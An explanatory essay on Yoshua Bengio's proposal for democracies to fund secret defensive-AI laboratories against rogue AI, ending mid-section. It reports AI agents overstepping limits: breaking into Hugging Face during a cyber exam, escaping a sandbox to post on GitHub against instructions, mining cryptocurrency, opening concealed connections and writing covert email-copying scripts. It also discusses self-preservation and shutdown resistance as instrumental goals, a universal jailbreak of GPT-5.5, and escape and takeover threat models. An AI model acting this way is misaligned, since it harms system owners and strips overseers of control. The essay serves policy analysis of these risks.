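# Coalitions of democracies against rogue AI, and government-led safety research

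## What is a rogue AI, and why might states need one another to deal with it?

A rogue AI is a powerful AI system that tries to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human intended them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defined the term this way in 2023 and proposed that democratic states prepare defences against such systems together and pay for the research those defences need. Bengio, who teaches at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. The three disagree about where deep learning is heading, which bears on whether such a coalition is needed.

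### What the term covers

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) sorts the harms of AI by whether people intend them and by whose aims conflict. People can deliberately use AI to cause harm through fraud, election interference, cyberattacks or the release of a biological agent. The AI may then do what its operator wants, and the conflict is between the operator and everyone else. People can also cause harm unintentionally, as when a system discriminates against women or people of colour, or feeds political polarisation, without its operator wanting it to. And people can lose control of an AI, typically because it has acquired a strong goal of preserving itself, so that its aims conflict with those of both its operator and society.

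Bengio uses "rogue AI" to cover both deliberate misuse and loss of control, but not discrimination or polarisation. His usage is wider than the one in most headlines, where "rogue" means that nobody wanted what the system did. It includes an obedient AI that a terrorist group uses to attack power stations. Grouping misuse with loss of control makes sense from the defender's side, because the engineers at the power station have much the same problem however the attack began.

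Misalignment is the gap between what people want from an AI system and what it actually pursues. Bengio explains it with a contract in which Party A relies on Party B to get something done. A has to put its wishes into words, but cannot list every circumstance in which it would care what B does. If B is very capable, it can satisfy every clause and still leave A dissatisfied, by finding a loophole or by following the letter of the contract while defeating its purpose. Economists study this problem between two companies, but in AI, A is a person and B is a machine. Making B more capable does not close the gap, and may well make loopholes easier to find. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the best-known incident of 2026 in these terms in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*: OpenAI asked its agents (AI programs that take long series of actions with little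 supervision) to do well on a cybersecurity exam, and they broke into another company, Hugging Face, for information that would help.

Bengio argues that a gap like this could lead to loss of control because some intermediate goals help with nearly any final goal. An AI achieves nothing once someone has switched it off, and it achieves more with more resources. So even a slightly misaligned AI may act to keep itself running. It would then resist shutdown, copy itself to other computers as a virus does, and try to secure electricity and whatever else it needs to run. Bengio presents this as a possibility and does not estimate how likely it is.

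The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that Bengio co-chairs, describes loss of control in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as a situation in which people can no longer count on being able to steer an AI that acts on its own, keep it within limits or shut it down. People can lose control by degrees. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), uses a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control, and places the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2.

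### Who builds the systems, and where

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes so much compute (the hardware and processing used to train and run AI) that only a handful of organisations can afford it. According to the UN panel's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of the total. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and almost none of the most capable models come from outside the United States and China. Compute is even more concentrated than notable models, with 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters located in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else.

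But even the two leaders depend on others. Three companies each have at least 80% of the world market for their step in producing AI chips: ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest chip patterns; TSMC, in East Asia, manufactures the most advanced chips; and Nvidia, in the United States, designs chips for AI.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for abuse and cut off customers. Others publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". Anyone with suitable hardware can then run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere or risking that a foreign supplier will withdraw the service. However, the developer cannot see what people do with the model or take it back, and users can retrain it until its safeguards weaken or vanish. The UN panel rates such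 a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none". It considers the safeguards on closed models the strongest available, but still insufficient.

### Why borders give little protection

Bengio wrote in 2023 that computer viruses, "like biological viruses, respect no borders", and a border would not stop an AI that copies itself over a network any more than it stops an email. People can also move a model across borders. Once a company in one state has published the weights, a group in another can run the model under that state's rules, or under none, and the damage may occur in a third state. In 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026), Hinton's examples of a disaster large enough to change governments' minds are a worldwide power cut and a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. The UN panel says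 that a local failure could spread across national boundaries and that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security".

The country with the weakest rules can therefore endanger the rest. If nineteen countries require developers to test their models before release and a twentieth does not, a developer in the twentieth can build what the others forbid, and the result can reach all of them. Bengio lists several ways such a gap might open: a state may have weak rules or none, a company or an army may skimp on safety to beat a rival, criminals may ignore the rules, and careless people may miss them. Trouble can also start outside American laboratories. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency and to open a concealed connection to an outside server, according to the Hindustan Times.

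The weakest-link argument is somewhat overstated. The most capable models come from so few places that, for now, American and Chinese law matters far more than anyone else's. Lax laws in a country without the chips to build such models do little damage until somebody publishes the weights of a sufficiently dangerous one. And although the weakest jurisdiction limits how well dangerous AI can be prevented, other countries can partly protect themselves against what is built elsewhere by securing their own banks and power grids.

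But few governments could manage that defence alone. The UN panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise even to assess a frontier model. It adds that developing AI now takes so much data, capital, compute, energy and talent that countries or other major players may need to form coalitions to pool them.

### Four responses that people confuse

National regulation binds companies within one state's reach. A government can, for example, require tests before release and keep a model that fails them off its market. Foreign companies have to comply only if they want to do business there, and a criminal group abroad has no reason to comply.

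A universal treaty would bind every state, including rivals. Bengio likes the comparison with nuclear weapons, and he explains the logic in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an early 2026 interview: "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa". If every state signed the treaty and kept to it, it would close the gap left by the twentieth country. But that requires every state to sign, and each needs some way to check on the others.

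A coalition of some states aims for less than a global agreement. Its members can start sharing defences, research, rules or supplies of chips without waiting for every government to join, but they cannot bind anyone outside the coalition.

In a joint research programme, governments pool money and scientists without binding themselves or anyone else. In September 2026, for example, Canada and Germany jointly awarded CAN$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded the year before to build a form of AI that people can trust, as The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* reports. The grant itself did not regulate any company or commit either country to defend the other.

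Proposals often mix these. The declaration that Finland's president and Norway's prime minister announced in September 2026 calls for international standards and laws that would bar failing systems from the market. Bengio's 2023 plan was a research programme inside a coalition of democracies. He also wanted regulation, and he wanted the coalition to work with a globally representative body that would set safety standards for every country. Someone can therefore object to one part, such as the exclusion of non-democracies from the laboratories, and accept the rest.

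### Is the danger real?

LeCun has "zero concerns" about the incidents of 2026. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called the sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test such agents, "leaky and horribly designed", and the whole series of incidents "totally preventable". According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he does worry that large technology companies will shape the rules to keep out new competitors.

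Others share his view. Andrew Ng, a former head of the Google Brain research group, complains in IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* that the same people keep changing their story to stop others from releasing software for free. A technology law scholar argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *The 'War Games' Problem* that nobody should be surprised when software without stated limits tries every route to its objective, a behavior computer scientists have known about for decades.

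Hinton sees a trend in the same events. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that he expects "more and more ability to escape control" as the systems get smarter, and doubts that people can keep outthinking them. He has put the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%, but has also said of the next ten years that "nobody really has a clue". By November 2026 he was comparing the summer's incidents to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and suggesting that an AI equivalent of Chernobyl might follow that year or the next. Bengio says loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three met that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

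The two camps disagree less about what happened in July than their tone suggests. An agent that does exactly what it was told, but breaks into a stranger's computers along the way, behaves like Party B in Bengio's contract. LeCun describes the same misalignment but calls it bad engineering. The UN panel allows for both descriptions. Its "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. LeCun differs from Bengio and the panel mainly on whether ordinary security, done properly, will keep working as the systems become more capable.

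LeCun's best evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, which found the same conditions behind all the incidents it examined. Some of the filters that block dangerous requests were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some way to reach the internet. Competent people can fix all of these problems. The agents also seem to have been pursuing the task at hand rather than any broader goal.

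But some facts in the institute's account fit poorly with his view too. The hole in OpenAI's sandbox was already there when earlier models met the same obstacle and gave up, so the change was in the models. Agents also did not always do what people had asked. One OpenAI model spent roughly an hour finding a gap in its sandbox so that it could post its results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, despite an explicit instruction to post them only to an internal channel.

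Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in 2025 that institutions could keep AI under control. According to The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control*, they now concede that companies applied basic controls worse than they had expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They still see little sign that agents have persistent goals of their own, and they point out that humans could intervene. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay with Nobel Suhendra, argues that a truly general intelligence would notice when a command had become absurd and question it, so an agent that carries on regardless is showing the limits of its intelligence. That may be a good objection to the word "rogue", but it is less reassuring for the owners of the computers involved.

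Certain evidence would show which forecast is right. According to The Indian Express, a stronger claim of lost control would require agents that pursue goals of their own, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly break through controls meant to contain them. Publishing the exact instructions from the 2026 tests would also help outsiders tell whether a model disobeyed or its prompt was careless. The best test is probably to fix the known faults and see whether agents still break out. LeCun is right if they stop and later models do not start again, but wrong if more capable models keep escaping from environments that good security engineers built to hold them.

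The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, logged 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, against an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Wider use of agents and closer press attention would also raise that number, so it cannot settle whether agents are doing things nobody asked for. A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is more relevant. An agent wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, apparently without anyone having asked it to. The Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran the scripts, and that OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

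Governments may have to decide what to do before the argument about control is settled. The UN panel calls this an evidence dilemma, because by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. But Bengio's definition of rogue AI also includes deliberate misuse, which is a danger whoever is right about control, since an agent that follows instructions exactly can still do harm when a criminal gives them. A government could therefore accept LeCun's account of every incident in 2026 and still want its neighbours' help against misuse.

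## What did Yoshua Bengio propose in 2023?

Bengio proposed that several democracies jointly fund a network of independent, non-profit laboratories, which would work in secret on AI systems able to defend people against rogue ones. He made the proposal between July and December 2023 in two statements to the US Senate, a short note to a federal advisory committee and the essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. The essay gives the fullest version, while the other texts add details and differ from it in a few places.

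### Regulation, open research and a Plan B

On 25 July 2023 Bengio testified before a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, made three recommendations. First, governments should scrutinise AI more closely than they do drugs, transport or nuclear power, using independent audits and criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities. Second, scientists should do much more research on AI safety and governance, and publish it openly to help lawmakers write better rules. Third, they should research countermeasures, meaning technical and institutional ways to detect, resist or stop a rogue AI after prevention has failed. They would do this third kind of research in highly secure laboratories and keep some of it classified. He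 cited the space programme and nuclear technology as precedents for the scale of investment.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the testimony and liked the idea of countermeasures. He said a new regulatory agency should invest in research against "autonomous, out-of-control scenarios", according to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He meant an agency that Congress would create, whereas Bengio wanted to spread the work across several countries.

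In the testimony, Bengio lists four things that determine how much harm an AI can do: who has access to it, how far its goals differ from what people want, how intelligent it is, and how much it can affect the world. Regulation can address all four, for instance by licensing the people who work with the most capable systems. Countermeasures mainly reduce the last, since a highly capable AI with bad goals does less damage to a society with good defences.

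By September Bengio was calling countermeasures "Plan B", because people would fall back on them when regulation failed. Besides gaps in regulation between countries, he expected the rules themselves to be imperfect or late, since nobody yet knew the best way to evaluate catastrophic risks. Regulation could still "push back the time when something really bad is going to happen", he told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in an interview that The Decoder summarises in *Yoshua Bengio fears catastrophic AI risks, calls for 'defense of humanity' organization*.

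Bengio's other reason for a Plan B is the size of the stakes. He writes that even "the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe" is unacceptable. But he also admits that a defensive AI could itself go rogue, so a government that applied this standard literally could never build one. It is more useful to ask whether the laboratories would remove more risk than they added, and Bengio does not try to estimate this.

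Bengio may not need such a strong principle. *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (Bengio, 2024) cites a survey of nearly 3,000 researchers who had published machine-learning papers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These are opinions, and the respondents have no track record of predicting such outcomes. But if the chance were anywhere near 10%, the ordinary reasons for buying insurance would be enough to justify a backup plan.

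Bengio imagines a rogue AI attacking with armies of AI "trolls" that study people online and persuade them individually, or with millions of computer viruses that coordinate in ways no human team could devise. Existing cybersecurity was built for human attackers. He thinks it logical to counter an enemy smarter than people with AI that is also smarter than people, so the laboratories would mainly build defensive AI. Most of the essay is about how to organise the people who build these systems rather than whether several of them could stop a rogue one.

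### How the network would work

In *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, the blog post that announced the essay, Bengio says the plan depends on avoiding a single point of failure, avoiding excessive concentrations of power, and having governance with an international and democratic mandate. Nearly every feature of the design follows from one of these requirements.

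Bengio wants several laboratories in several democracies, partly in case one of those countries stops being a democracy. If that country alone controlled the most advanced AI, it could dominate everyone else. If several laboratories were at a similar level, the remaining democracies could counterbalance it. Having several laboratories would also help protect against accidents. If one unintentionally created a rogue AI, that AI would not be the most powerful system in the world, provided that the laboratory had been sharing its progress with the others. Defences also have to run in many countries to be of much use, and governments are more likely to deploy defences that their own scientists helped to build.

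Bengio also gave a scientific reason, telling the Senate that one central laboratory would probably be less efficient than a network whose members pursue independent lines of research. The early advances in deep learning came from a few groups that competed a little and built on one another's results, and he would like to reproduce those conditions.

The testimony mentions "several countries" and multilateral oversight, but does not restrict the network to democracies. That restriction appears about a week later in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, a note for a 3 August meeting of a US advisory committee on AI. In it, Bengio (2023) describes a "coalition of democratic countries" and suggests that the members might be the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He notes that such a group would give the effort access to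 AI talent outside the United States. The September essay names no members.

The laboratories would be non-profit because investors press companies to increase revenue. A company has reason to keep an important discovery to itself, which would slow everyone else's work on defences and could put the company far ahead of the rest of the network. Bengio also argues that AI is safer if it cannot act on its own, but such systems have far fewer commercial uses, so a company seeking market share would be tempted to build AI that can.

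Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories. Bengio worries that a government in charge would use advances in AI against foreign armies, foreign competitors or its own political opponents. He proposes that the democracies negotiate the funding together, so that they agree to rule out such uses and each can object if another tries to bring them back. The laboratories' only mission would be to defend humanity safely against rogue AI, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. He fears that without this ban, other countries would respond with an arms race in which everyone cut corners on safety.

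The laboratories in the network would share their results with each other, but they would keep many of their methods, and any discovery that made AI more capable, secret from outsiders. In the August note Bengio compares them to academic laboratories whose work is classified. They would also work closely with member countries' security services, which know where the vulnerabilities are and would have to put the defences in place.

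An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories and set their safety standards and governance rules. It might also pool their computing resources and part of their funding to help pay for hardware. Bengio wants to link this organisation to a global institution such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries do not hold all the power at the expense of poorer ones. The testimony also proposes a worldwide treaty covering countermeasures as well as safety, and a UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

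If the laboratories discovered something safe and useful, in medicine or climate research for example, they would pass it to universities and companies so that everyone could benefit. In August Bengio also saw shared benefits as a way to win agreement, since poorer countries would have a reason to sign a treaty and accept international monitoring if they received some of the gains from AI in return.

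### Why only democracies?

Bengio would limit the network to democracies partly because it is meant to protect democracy and human rights, which he considers valuable in themselves and easily lost. He warns that AI could help any government increase its control through surveillance, automated policing and weapons. He also argues that authoritarian regimes make worse decisions, because nobody can check a leader who is sure of himself, and that they care more about keeping power than about the safety of their own people or anyone else's. He concludes that they are more likely to handle powerful AI unsafely.

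He supports the claim about decisions with a comparison from machine learning. A system that learns by maximum likelihood picks the one explanation under which the observed data would be most probable, and then acts as though that explanation were true. A Bayesian system keeps all the plausible explanations, weights each according to the evidence and combines their predictions. If *D* is the data, *h* an explanation and *y* an outcome, the Bayesian prediction is:

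P(y | D) = Σ P(y | h) × P(h | D), summed over every explanation h

For example, a government might have to decide whether to switch on a new AI that is either safe or has a hidden fault. After testing, it is 70% confident that the AI is safe. Switching on a safe AI has a value of 1, and switching on a faulty one has a value of −10. A leader who considers only the more likely possibility, that the AI is safe, expects a value of 1 and switches it on. A Bayesian weighs both possibilities by their probability, expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, and leaves it off. According to Bengio, dictators tend to decide like the leader who considers only one possibility, and democracies like the Bayesian.

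The arithmetic is correct, but real democracies often don't average opinions this way. A party with 51% of the seats may carry out its whole programme, which is more like picking the most likely explanation than averaging over all of them. Elections also weight opinions by how many people hold them, while Bayes's theorem weights explanations by evidence, and most voters can be wrong about a technical question. Bengio concedes that dictators might act faster, which could be an advantage against an attack that spreads in minutes.

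In the democracies that build frontier models, company executives make most of the choices about what to train and when to release it. In Bengio's network, a small number of scientists and officials with access to classified work would make those choices. Neither group becomes more careful simply because its country holds elections. The Bayesian comparison is a better argument for giving people who disagree the power to stop each other than for democracy itself, and a board drawn from several countries could do that even if some of them were not democratic.

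The claim about motives is strong for misuse, because a regime that already spies on its citizens would probably use better AI to spy on them more. It is weaker for loss of control, because a ruler who wants above all to stay in power has strong reason to fear a machine he cannot switch off. Democracies also have bad motives. Bengio's list of those who might skimp on safety includes companies and military bodies, and he does not say that only authoritarian countries have them. Most of the incidents of summer 2026 began with American companies. That is too little evidence to show which kind of state is safer, especially since the United States builds so many of the most capable models, but it is a reason not to be very confident that democracies will be careful.

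The value of democracy itself seems to be his best premise. Even if authoritarian governments were just as prudent, people in democracies would have good reason not to hand them the most powerful AI. But this only justifies keeping control of the defensive systems. It doesn't justify withholding safety methods or refusing to negotiate, and Bengio does not think it does. He expects the network to share some of its safety methods with all countries. On regulation, he told the advisory committee that the "immediate and primary action" should be talks with China, to agree on principles for managing AI risks and on a commitment not to use powerful AI to attack or destabilise each other.

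Democracies are fragile, and a member that turned authoritarian would keep everything the others had shared. The other members would have systems of comparable power, as Bengio intends, but so would the new regime. He does not explain who would decide that a member no longer qualified, or how the network would cut it off in time.

### Can a secret laboratory answer to the public?

Bengio has two reasons for secrecy. If the laboratories published their defences, criminals or a rogue AI with internet access could study them and design attacks to get around them. Publishing advances in AI capabilities would help others build the next dangerous system. In his December statement to the Senate, *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) also points out that stripping the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 cost only a few hundred dollars. Anyone who obtained a defensive AI might turn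 it into a weapon just as cheaply.

But Bengio also describes the essence of democracy as everyone having a voice, and citizens have little say in a programme whose results they are not allowed to see. They could not tell whether a laboratory had kept to its mission, spent its money well or built something reckless. Scientists outside the network could not check its work for mistakes either, and such checks are a large part of the purpose of open research.

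Bengio offers two partial remedies. In the testimony, he suggests that auditors could check the laboratories against safety rules set by the participating governments and the international community. In the December statement, he suggests a board that includes civil society, independent academics and representatives of other countries. He doesn't specify in either text whether these outsiders would see the classified work. Giving them access would mean more people know the secrets, but without it they would have to take the laboratories' word. Parliaments face the same choice with intelligence agencies, and many let a few members see secret material on behalf of the rest. A similar arrangement might work here, though legislators may find a briefing on how an AI acquires its goals harder to follow than one on intelligence work.

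Someone would also have to decide which results to publish. Bengio wants to publish safety methods and useful applications but keep defences and advances in capability secret, and a single discovery can belong to all four categories. For example, a way of making an AI follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, easier to sell and more useful to an army. Bengio gives the umbrella body authority over safety standards but does not say who would make these decisions, or whether a country outside the network could appeal.

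Secrecy also makes the ban on military dominance less believable. Bengio accepts that his approach to confidentiality resembles military research, but says the conflict he expects is between humanity and rogue AI. A government outside the coalition could not confirm this. It would see rival states building very powerful AI in secret, in close contact with their security services, and might start the arms race that the ban was meant to prevent. Inspections could reassure it, but they would also reveal some of what the laboratories were hiding.

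Spreading the work over laboratories in several countries protects the network if one laboratory fails, but it also creates more places to steal the same secrets from, and a thief only has to get into the least secure one. Bengio calls for "highly secure" laboratories without discussing this trade-off.

### Who pays, and who is in charge?

Joint funding solves part of the problem of independence. If five governments contributed equally, none could easily impose conditions that the other four disliked, but the contributions would probably be unequal. In a network of the Five Eyes, the United States would have by far the largest economy and most of the computing power, and it could threaten to withdraw its money or its hardware. Pooling the hardware under the umbrella organisation might weaken that threat, but whoever ran the pool could then decide which laboratories had to wait, which would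 recreate the single strong authority that Bengio wants to avoid.

Equal contributions would not help if the members all wanted the same wrong thing. Allies might agree that a military advantage over a common rival was good for humanity, and vote to relax the rules. The people most likely to object would be outside the coalition, which is a good reason to take seriously Bengio's proposals for a link to the United Nations and board seats for other countries. But he says little about what powers the United Nations or those countries would have, and a seat on a board that can only give advice would not stop a determined group of funders.

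Bengio does not seem to have been worried about American leadership in itself. He ended the July testimony by urging the United States to play the same leading role in protecting humanity as it had played in advancing AI, though he was addressing US senators. Still, it is hard to combine leadership by one country with a network that no country dominates, and later designs involved a trade-off between the two.

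### Does the defence add to the danger?

The hardest problem in the plan is that the laboratories would have to build some of the most powerful AI in the world. Bengio wants defensive AIs to be more intelligent than rogue ones, so the scientists building the defensive AIs would have to advance the same capabilities that make AI dangerous. He concedes in the same essay that nobody knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe. In December he described the members of the network as "Frontier AI labs" and wrote that if one of their AGIs (AI systems that match or surpass people at most or all knowledge work) went rogue, the others would help defend humanity.

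Bengio also wrote that without more progress on controlling AI, "we must not precipitate an AI race", because a race could produce the rogue systems that the laboratories are meant to guard against. This suggests that the laboratories should learn how to make AI safe before they build powerful defensive systems. His main recommendation in the December statement would likewise require developers of potentially catastrophic AI to demonstrate its safety before they fully train or deploy it. He does not exempt the laboratories he proposed, and an exemption would be hard to justify.

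But studying safety first only works if everyone else waits too. If companies keep making their models more capable in the meantime, the network's defensive AIs will be weaker than the systems they are meant to stop. If the network races to keep up, it takes the risks it was created to reduce. Regulation, Bengio's Plan A, is supposed to slow the companies down, so Plan B depends on it working at least in part. If regulation failed completely, the network's laboratories would be under the most pressure to rush their safety work.

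Keeping up is harder than the essay makes it sound. Bengio assumes that whoever builds a rogue AI will probably start from the latest published research, so a secret network could stay ahead by adding its own unpublished discoveries. This may be true of a terrorist group, but not of a system that escapes from a leading company, because such companies have secret discoveries too. To stay ahead of them, the network would need comparable talent and hardware, which is presumably why Bengio used the space programme as a comparison.

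One option is to build a defensive AI that lacks some of a rogue AI's abilities. It might find software flaws, screen orders for dangerous DNA or warn of an attack without being able to pursue long-term goals. Bengio seemed to lean toward this approach when he remarked that an AI is safer when it cannot act autonomously, and he later founded LawZero to develop that kind of system. It is still unclear whether an AI that only advises people could respond quickly enough to one that acts without them.

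### From a coalition to a global public good

Bengio revised his July 2023 testimony for the Harvard Data Science Review as *Government Interventions to Avert Future Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2024). The revision is more specific about the purpose of the classified research, which is to design aligned AI systems that can safely protect people from bad actors and from dangerous AI that nobody controls. He also calls for strong democratic control of powerful AI, whether governments or companies hold it. He distrusts both, which counts against reading the 2023 plan as a proposal to let states take over from companies.

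Bengio returned to the subject in December 2025 with *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, an essay for the Digitalist Papers series. He sorts the catastrophic risks into destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs (Bengio, 2025). In 2023, concentration of power was mostly a danger that he designed the laboratories to avoid, but here it is a separate category. He also uses "rogue AI" more narrowly than before, no longer including misuse by weak actors, which he now lists separately.

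Bengio argues that societies should recognise these risks as global and manage transformative AI as a global public good. The phrase builds on the announcement of the earlier plan, which described "public good" laboratories, but it shifts the emphasis from what democracies should build together to what everyone has at stake. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. AI itself doesn't fit this definition, since a company can refuse to sell access, but protection from a rogue AI comes much closer. If a coalition stops a system that is copying itself around the world, countries that contributed nothing are protected from it too.

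Countries that contribute nothing would still benefit from the protection, so every government has a reason to let others pay. A few countries may decide that the protection is worth funding anyway, which helps explain why a small coalition might form, but it would be hard to sustain because their taxpayers may not agree for long. Bengio's 2023 plan offers the wider world a share of the benefits without requiring it to share the cost. The 2025 essay used global language, but by 2026 he was still looking for a smaller group willing to go first, and he appealed to Canada and its allies to act together.

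## Would several defensive AIs stop a rogue one?

Whoever ends up paying for Bengio's laboratories, they protect nobody unless the AI systems they build can actually stop a rogue one. Bengio wrote in 2023 that a rogue AI from one laboratory "will face several good AIs of at least equal capability" if the laboratories share their progress. That argument has four premises:

1. A rogue AI that is smarter than people will beat human defenders.
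2. Defensive AIs of equal ability can hold it off.
3. Laboratories that share their progress will have defensive AIs of that ability.
4. The defensive AIs will themselves stay under human control.

Defensive AI is needed only if people cannot cope with a rogue AI on their own. Building defensive AIs will not be enough if they are too weak, and it will make matters worse if they escape control.

### Could people cope on their own?

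A top chess program will predictably beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare this to a superintelligence, an AI smarter than people at practically everything. They consider it futile to list the ways such a system might defeat people, and they warn that it could get around any countermeasure with a strategy nobody had foreseen.

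The chess comparison is a little unfair to people, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces, while a rogue AI would start with hardly any. It would run on hardware that somebody else owns, and the same paper accepts that it would depend on human industry for energy and chips until robots improve. The paper also distinguishes intelligence from affordances, which are the things a system is able to do. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be brilliant but cannot act on the world. The premise therefore requires a system that is both much smarter than people and well connected. An internet connection might be enough, since the head of an organisation can now do the job entirely remotely.

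Current models are not that smart, but they can already do some of an expert hacker's work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anyone with enough hardware can also run many copies of a model at once. Still, a simulation does not show how the model would do against a security team that noticed the break-in and fought back. The missing controls behind the incidents of summer 2026 also suggest that people have not yet tried very hard to contain AI systems. They can probably contain today's systems if they take the trouble, but they would probably lose to a much smarter one with free use of the internet, which is the case Bengio has in mind.

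### When attack is easier than defence

Defensive AIs that are as capable as a rogue one are not enough if it can do damage faster than they can repair it. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that having friendly superintelligences is "no guarantee of protection" against rogue ones. This is significant because the 2023 plan relied on equal capability.

In their example, a rogue AI prepares in secret and then releases a lethal, highly contagious virus. A friendly AI of equal ability might design a vaccine very quickly, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it, which could take months or years. Many would die in the meantime, and the attacker could release a second virus before the first vaccine was ready. A smarter defender would only speed up the design, which is already quick. Sharing research between laboratories would not help much either, because the defenders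 would still lack factories and completed clinical trials.

The balance is harder to judge in cybersecurity. An attacker needs only one hole in a network, while a defender has to find nearly all of them and then get every owner of an affected machine to install the fix. But defenders can read their own source code and start before anyone attacks. AI's ability to find flaws helps whichever side uses it first. According to the 2025 paper, AI models had already found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

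Companies have tried to give defenders access to AI's cyber capabilities before attackers get it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public but trained it to refuse dangerous cyber requests, except from users it had vetted. Anthropic did not release Mythos, a model of similar ability. Neither approach looks very secure. Within six hours, the AI Security Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards on any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer took a leak involving Mythos as a sign that Anthropic's security was too weak to protect such capabilities.

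None of this shows whether AI will ultimately favour attackers or defenders. Matching a rogue AI's ability seems most likely to be enough when defenders can prepare for an attack and spread fixes quickly, as they can with some software updates. It seems least likely to be enough in biology. A coalition that relied on matching a rogue AI's intelligence would therefore be less protected against a pandemic, one of the worst catastrophes, than against some others.

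### What a lead of a few months is worth

Sharing progress can keep the laboratories at similar levels of capability, but a rogue AI may come from outside their network. It could start as an open-weight model that a criminal group has retrained, or escape from a company that is ahead of every laboratory in the network.

Open-weight models are not far behind the frontier. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. This is the company's own estimate of general performance, and the gap in hacking could be larger or smaller. If it is the same, people could expect to download a model with GPT-5.5's hacking abilities between about July and October 2026, and then remove any safeguards. Until then, defenders with access to the best models could find and fix the flaws that such a model could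 exploit, though this would do little for organisations that take a year to replace vulnerable software.

The faster AI is improving, the larger the gap in ability that a six-month lead represents. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude in early 2025 matched or beat good human programmers on jobs of a few hours but fell behind on longer ones. A little over a year later, GPT-5.5 could do hacking work that would take an expert 20 hours. These results do not give a growth rate, because programming and hacking are different kinds of work, but they suggest that AI's abilities can change a lot in six months.

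Suppose, for illustration, that the length of job an AI can finish doubles every four months. Defenders with a lead of *m* months would then have an AI that can finish jobs 2^(m/4) times as long as the rogue AI can, which is about 1.7 times for a three-month lead and 2.8 times for six. If doubling took a year, a six-month lead would give a factor of only 1.4. Faster progress makes a six-month lead a bigger advantage, but the defenders still have only six months to use it, and the hospitals and power companies they are trying to protect may not install updates any faster.

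The same arithmetic works against the network if the network is behind. If a company six months ahead lost control of its best model, the laboratories would face a rogue AI that could finish jobs almost three times as long as their own systems could. Those systems could all match one another and still be too weak to stop it. The premise that sharing produces defenders as capable as the rogue AI is therefore plausible if the rogue comes from inside the network or from published weights, but doubtful if it comes from a leading company.

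Sharing a new method also takes time, because the laboratory that receives it still has to train a model with it, which might take months. Sharing a copy of the finished model would let other laboratories catch up immediately, but they would also get any flaws it had.

### Five laboratories and one shared flaw

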